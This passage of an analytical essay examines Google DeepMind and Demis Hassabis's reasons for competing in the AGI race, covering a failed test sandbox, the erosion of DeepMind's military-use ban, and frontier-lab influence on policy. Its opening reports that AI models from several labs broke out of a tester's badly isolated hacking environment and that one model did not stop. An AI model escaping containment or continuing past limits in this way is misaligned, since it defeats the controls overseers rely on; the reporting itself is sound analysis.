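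Google also said that its safety checks had worked as intended, which is half true at best. The model's training seems to have worked, because the model stopped without anyone telling it to. Anthropic's Claude didn't stop in a similar test, according to ETV Bharat. But the barrier around the Google model's test failed completely, and the plan calls for such barriers because developers can't be sure a model will behave well. The case also casts some doubt on the decision to leave mistakes to ordinary safety engineering, because that engineering failed in an ordinary way at a firm that specialises in testing dangerous AI.

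The same firm, Irregular, had run tests in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke out in similar ways. When developers share a tester, one error by that tester can affect most of the industry at once, but the tester can also fix it for all of them. Irregular said that it told the affected laboratories in late July and had since corrected the known faults on its side.

Google informed the three companies and, according to a spokesperson, the authorities, but saw no need to tell the public. It confirmed the story on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google had been one of the few AI laboratories that had not disclosed a security lapse. If Google learned of the breaches when Irregular told the laboratories, it went about seven weeks without disclosing them to the public.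 During that time Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's call for more caution.

Google didn't break its framework by staying silent, because the framework doesn't require it to publish such incidents or warn competitors. But a warning could have helped the other laboratories. About two months passed between the Gemini breaches and Irregular's message to its customers, and any of those customers might have been running tests in the same faulty environment. A rule that testers and developers must tell each other about such faults within days wouldn't require anyone to slow down or give up a lead.

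## The argument for staying at the frontier

Hassabis has voiced misgivings about the race while running one of its main competitors. At Stanford in May 2026, he described the environment in which AI was arriving as "not the ideal. Far from it", according to McDowell's transcript. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that a month earlier he told a London audience about a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI safely over the line was much more important than the commercial race.

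He has mostly mentioned his reasons for competing only in passing. He said at Stanford that DeepMind is important but "only one actor in this space", which implies that it can't end the race by leaving. He said he had spent years "planning and building influence" and would do what he could. He wanted the leading laboratories to inform regulation because they see what is happening "at the coalface". According to Mallaby in Brunswick Review's *Can a Great Person Be Good?*, his last answer to people who worry about AI is that he is a good person and will guide it responsibly if he is in control.

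Together these remarks make an argument that depends on four claims:

1. Other developers will build AGI even if this laboratory stops.
2. Only developers at the frontier can do much to shape AGI and the rules for it.
3. This laboratory is more careful than those that would take its place.
4. Its competing doesn't make the race so much faster or more dangerous that the harm cancels the benefit.

If all four are true, someone who would much prefer a CERN should still compete until there is one.

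Hassabis would probably want to build AGI even if the argument failed. He told Perrigo that he would be very worried about society if nothing like AI were on its way, and compared AI to the cavalry. Mallaby describes Hassabis's science as a spiritual quest. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but Hassabis has wanted to build AGI since he was a teenager, and people tend to be easily convinced by reasons for doing what they already want to do.

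### Would others build it anyway?

By late 2026 it is hard to deny that if Google had closed DeepMind after its bad summer, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the Chinese laboratories would have carried on, and many of DeepMind's researchers would have joined them. Google had tried a milder form of restraint in 2022, when it held back working chatbots. It feared that their made-up answers would damage its reputation for reliable information, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with the biographer. OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the public minded the errors much less than Google had expected. Google's motive was mainly commercial, but holding back for safety reasons wouldn't have stopped OpenAI either.

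The claim is weaker for earlier years. In *Book review*, a LessWrong essay about Mallaby's biography, the reviewer doubts that the race was ever inevitable. The reviewer notes that countries have agreed on nuclear treaties even when they were more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now, and suspects that China is a "rationalization" for a competition that people wanted for less noble reasons.

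One laboratory leaving the race could still affect when AGI arrives. Hassabis should see some value in a six-month delay, since he says society has very little time to prepare. The delay would probably be shorter if Google's researchers and computers went to its competitors. Google might slow the race more by refusing to sell chips to Anthropic than by stopping work on Gemini.

Mallaby applies the same reasoning to Hassabis, who sometimes fantasises about leaving for a professorship at Princeton. Mallaby argues that his departure would make the world no safer, because "We would just get somebody else running Google DeepMind". Somebody else took over in August 2026, though Hassabis stayed on as chair. Either the handover made the world less safe, or it didn't matter much for safety that Hassabis was in charge. The argument for staying assumes that someone else would build AGI if a leader left,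 but that an equally careful replacement would be hard to find.

### How much influence does a frontier laboratory have?

The best example of Hassabis's influence on governments is the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Mallaby says Hassabis suggested it to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and urged him to invite China, which attended. Britain, the United States and a few other countries then set up AI safety institutes. Mallaby told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that a DeepMind scientist became chief scientist of the British institute.

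This influence faded fairly quickly. The next summit, in Seoul, was still broadly about safety. But at the third, in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance called for deregulation. Mallaby thinks that summit became a conference about accelerating AI, and he describes the fourth, in India, as similar.

The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic all took the idea of a standards body seriously when Gemini trailed several competitors. A serious laboratory, a Nobel Prize and many contacts seem to have been enough to get it a hearing. This is a good reason for Google to stay near the frontier, but hardly a reason to try to win the race to AGI.

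People without a frontier laboratory can influence governments too. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and politicians have listened to him a great deal since. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, chairs the international scientific report on AI safety that grew out of the Bletchley summit. But neither can change how Google trains Gemini, which someone inside the company should be better able to do.

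### The ban on military use

Military use is the easiest case for judging whether DeepMind's leaders have had such influence inside Google, because the founders made their wishes clear at the start and much of what followed is public.

| Date | Commitment or decision | Uses that it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Condition of DeepMind's sale | All military and weapons uses of DeepMind's technology |
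| June 2018 | Google's AI Principles | Weapons, and surveillance that violates international norms |
| July 2018 | Pledge signed by Hassabis, Jeff Dean and DeepMind | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| February 2025 | Revised AI Principles | None by name |
| 2026 | Agreement with the US Department of War | Reportedly, nothing lawful |

Google as a whole never adopted DeepMind's strict ban. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and Pichai published the AI Principles, which listed four kinds of application the company wouldn't pursue. But he wrote that Google would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. As Google used more of DeepMind's technology in its products, this looser rule came to govern how the technology was used.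 In May 2024 nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter asking for an end to military contracts, without success.

On 4 February 2025 Google dropped the list of forbidden applications. Hassabis and James Manyika, the senior vice president who oversees Google's research and its work on technology and society, announced the new version of the principles in a blog post. When Perrigo asked about it, Hassabis said "Nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental one had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He added that Google still had to respect international law and human rights, and that anyone could now use free models such as DeepSeek or Llama for anything.

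This defence isn't convincing. In its 2018 principles, Google also weighed benefits against risks, but it listed some things it wouldn't do whatever the result. Such a list is useful because a company under pressure can usually find large benefits in what it wants to do. The point about free models is reasonable for routine work like translating documents, but armies that pay Google presumably want something better than they can download.

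Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that it had basically kept that label for the Chinese company Huawei. He concludes that one principled leader can't change much, because the Pentagon can buy from somebody else.

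Google was one of the companies the department could buy from. That spring, Google agreed to let the department use its models for any lawful purpose, including classified work. According to press reports, the contract says that the AI isn't intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful decisions. Google presented the agreement as a responsible way to support national security and said it still opposed those two uses without such oversight.

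Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, tried for months to prevent the agreement and resigned after Google signed it. By his account, more than 250 DeepMind employees signed his petition asking Jeff Dean, then the laboratory's chief scientist, to fight the deal. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic but didn't champion Turner's proposal for a review body, which Turner wanted him to lead. Turner finally wrote to Hassabis, who told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff. They did not act on it before Google signed.

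Turner thinks that Hassabis and Dean should explain how the deal fits their 2018 pledge, renounce the pledge or quit. He also quotes Hassabis's "nothing's changed" against him, though Hassabis said it to Perrigo a year before the deal, about the change of principles that made the deal possible. Hassabis may have argued against the deal in private. Mallaby says he likes to pick his moments and avoid public confrontations. There is little public evidence either way, and outsiders can't tell whether someone who works this way has any influence.

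Mallaby's conclusion about principled leaders also depends on what the other leaders do. If every leading American developer had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon could not have bought an equally good model without accepting them. Each company could tell itself that refusing was pointless because the others would sell, and each company that sold made refusal by the rest less effective.

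The AI researcher Andreas Kirsch connects the agreement with what Hassabis did after Project Mario failed. He quotes Hassabis saying he wanted to put the energy from those negotiations into "creating real trust", and that "Safety isn't about governance structures". This trust may have won DeepMind plenty of things that outsiders never hear about, but after 12 years hardly anything is left of the ban on military use. DeepMind's leaders had made that ban a condition of the sale, and later had published principles and a public pledge as well.

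### More careful than whom?

If Google left the race, either a reckless company or Anthropic might take its place. Anthropic has admitted outside evaluators on generous terms and delayed training its next model. Google hasn't announced anything comparable, so it is hard to argue that Google is more careful than Anthropic, although in the badly isolated hacking tests Gemini stopped without anyone telling it to and Claude didn't. Google may well be more careful than some other developers.

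At the London event, Mallaby said he was very confident that Hassabis's values were good, after interviewing him at length and talking to 100 people around him. That is better evidence than the public has about most chief executives. But a company can be less careful than the person who runs it, and Hassabis no longer runs this one. Mallaby also told Brunswick Review that "trust me" was not very reassuring as a final safeguard.

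According to TBPN Digest, Hassabis has been harder on himself, telling Mallaby that he was succeeding as an AI inventor and failing as an AI steward. The argument for competing could still hold, since a failing steward may do better than whoever would replace him. But it justifies his work as an inventor by the good he can do as a steward, so there is less good to weigh against the harm of racing than he had hoped.

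Suppose that six developers, including Google, are equally likely to build AGI first, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if Google gets there first and 20 per cent if anyone else does. Google's presence in the race then lowers the overall risk from 20 per cent to about 18.3 per cent. But if the extra competition makes the others hurry, so that their risk rises from 20 to 22 per cent, the overall risk returns to 20 per cent and the benefit of Google's care is lost.

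In this example Google is twice as safe as its rivals, yet it lowers the overall risk by less than two percentage points because it probably won't be first. It could do as much good by helping to bring in a rule that lowered its rivals' risk from 20 to 18 per cent. The argument for competing therefore depends less on Google's own caution than on its influence over the other developers and how much it makes them hurry.

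### Does Google speed up the race?

In February 2025 Sergey Brin wrote in a memo to Google's Gemini staff, reported by *The New York Times*, that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and that Google could win it but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. He called 60 hours a week the sweet spot of productivity and recommended being in the office at least every weekday. He also complained that Google was building "nanny products" with too many filters, and wanted the company to trust its users more. Earlier that month, Hassabis had warned in Paris about the hazards of an AI race.

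The memo was aimed at Google's own employees, and Google's products have probably affected its rivals more than the memo did. Gemini 3, for instance, set off OpenAI's "code red". Even without Google, OpenAI would have hurried somewhat because of competition from Anthropic. But a third strong competitor, with more money than the other two, very likely adds to the pressure.

Hassabis told Axios in Paris that Google had published almost all its innovations, including the transformer, and acknowledged, "Clearly that makes progress go faster." Less than two months later, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made publication harder. Researchers described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and said they had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. One said he couldn't imagine the lab releasing the transformer papers now.

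By Hassabis's reasoning, publishing less should slow the race, as he wants. The reported purpose was to keep a competitive edge, but rivals lose access to Google's ideas either way. Keeping safety research secret does more harm. The *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had stopped a paper that made Gemini look worse than OpenAI's GPT-4, and another, about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, that it feared would seem hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and Google says it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. A laboratory that wanted a slower and safer race could delay papers on making models more capable and quickly publish those on making them safe.

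Google also funds some of its competition. Court documents from early 2025 showed that Google had invested more than $3 billion in Anthropic, which competes with Gemini, and owned about 14 per cent of it, without any votes or a board seat. Google is also a founding investor in Discovery Loop, Dean and Ghemawat's new company, though it is too early to know whether that company will compete with Gemini.

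This money speeds up the race, because Anthropic spends much of it on computing power. It may also make the rivalry slightly less intense. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger can rise when teams care more about losing to each other, and a company that owns part of its rival loses less if the rival wins. If every leading developer held a larger stake in each of the others, they would have even less incentive to cut corners and might find it easier to agree on shares in a joint project. Google's 14 per cent stake is too small to have much of either effect. It also carries no votes, so Google has no say in how careful Anthropic is, though Anthropic has not been the company most in need of supervision.

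### "Democracies should lead"

In the post announcing the end of the weapons ban, Hassabis and Manyika also gave a reason for competing that was unrelated to Google's own virtues. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They also wrote that companies and governments that share these values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and supports national security.

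The post is about countries, so it doesn't claim a lead of any kind for Google. Taken literally, it calls for the democracies as a group to have a competitive lead, which they would have if they were one week ahead of China. But a lead of even a few weeks wouldn't do much about Hassabis's worry that democratic values might not win out, though a decisive lead might.

Hassabis doesn't seem to think the democracies have a large lead. In his Bloomberg interview of January 2026, he said Chinese companies were "maybe only six months behind", though they had yet to show they could innovate beyond the frontier (Stellar Moments summarises his remarks). Mallaby doubts that the American lead will ever be more than a few months, since Chinese laboratories can train their own models on the outputs of each new American one. It can take a year or more to turn a model into something an army can use, so he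 thinks a lead of three or four months hardly matters.

He also rejects the idea that whoever first gets AI to improve itself will leave everyone else behind, because a laboratory with much better software would still have to build data centres, find electricity for them and fit the AI into existing institutions, for example by going to law firms one by one. This is a good argument that AI will take time to replace lawyers. It is less reassuring about a laboratory that uses its AI mainly for more AI research, or to break into its rivals' computers, because neither requires other institutions to adopt the AI.

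If Mallaby is right, the democracies gain little from their lead and could share a project with China without losing much. He suggests a bargain in which the United States allows China more advanced chips, and China makes safety a priority and stops releasing its models' weights. If he is wrong, a lead of six months could become decisive, and calling for democracies to lead would then mean calling for them to be able to decide about AGI for everyone else. Chinese leaders can't be sure whether he is right, so they would be prudent to prepare for the possibility that he is wrong.

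This fits awkwardly with a CERN for AGI that includes China, and with Hassabis's later remark at Davos that the West couldn't do this alone. He could want both, with the democracies staying ahead until a joint project exists and then joining it with China, perhaps with a majority of the votes. But the post invites only those who share democratic values to work together, and it appeared alongside a decision that made it easier to sell AI to Western armies, so readers in Beijing would have had little reason to think it invited China.

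### Where Google's leaders differ

Among DeepMind's leaders, Shane Legg comes closest to Hassabis's views on cooperation. In 2011 Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of engineered diseases. He also signed the employees' statement on pacing, but has said less than Hassabis about what sort of institution should take the last steps to AGI.

On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025, Pichai said that the risk from AI was pretty high, but that he was optimistic because people would come together to prevent a catastrophe as the danger grew. They may, but this assumes that they will recognise the danger in time, and a company that makes this assumption can carry on until they do. Pichai opposed giving DeepMind independence from Google, and in August 2026 he told the staff to accelerate.

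Brin says openly that he wants Google to build AGI first. He joined Hassabis on stage at Google's developer conference in May 2025 and said, "we fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI". Hassabis has also told his staff that Google would lead, but he usually adds that he wishes the world had developed AGI another way. Brin has said little in public about any similar regrets.

Kavukcuoglu's position is the hardest to determine, although his views now matter most for the laboratory's daily work. His best-known statements are announcements of new models, and when he took over he stressed speed and an unchanged mission. That mission has included both safety and building AGI from the beginning, so his support for it is little evidence of what he would give up for a joint project. Brin's position is not much clearer, since the record consists largely of a leaked memo, reports of staff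 meetings and a few appearances on stage.

Some of these differences come from their jobs. A chief executive with shareholders talks about acceleration, while a chair who is free to think about AGI's arrival talks about cooperation. But Pichai, Brin and Kavukcuoglu have more control over Google's money and models than Hassabis and Legg do, so the people who most favour cooperation could not make Google cooperate.

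### An argument that every developer can make

Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that every early AI laboratory began with people saying they mustn't destroy humanity. DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI first because they thought they would be careful. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build it first, and presented themselves as the virtuous alternative. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and argued that, if powerful AI was coming anyway, it was better for developers who cared about safety to be at the frontier. American and Chinese officials can make the same argument about each other's countries.

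Several developers can make this argument about themselves and all be right, because each only has to be more careful than whoever would replace it. If six companies are racing and the least careful would take the place of any other that dropped out, the other five can all truthfully say that the world is better off with them in the race.

AGI will arrive soon whatever Google does because OpenAI, Anthropic and others are building it, and each of them can say the same about its own rivals, including Google. But whether AGI arrives soon does depend on what all these companies do together. So the argument can justify one company's decision to keep competing, but it can't show that the race is unavoidable or a good idea.

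The argument also appeals most to people who would like to win anyway. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "so consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission, though Mallaby thinks this is normal for successful founders. Such a founder may sincerely believe he competes only because he has to, and it would be hard for anyone, including him, to check whether that is true.

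A company that competes reluctantly should show some outward signs of it, though. It should be willing to give up some of its advantage to make cooperation possible, for example by letting outsiders verify what it does or by joining a rival in refusing a contract the rival has already turned down. It should also be able to say in advance what would persuade it that staying in the race was doing more harm than good. Without some such condition, the argument justifies competing whether the company is ahead and has influence to use or is behind and needs to regain it.
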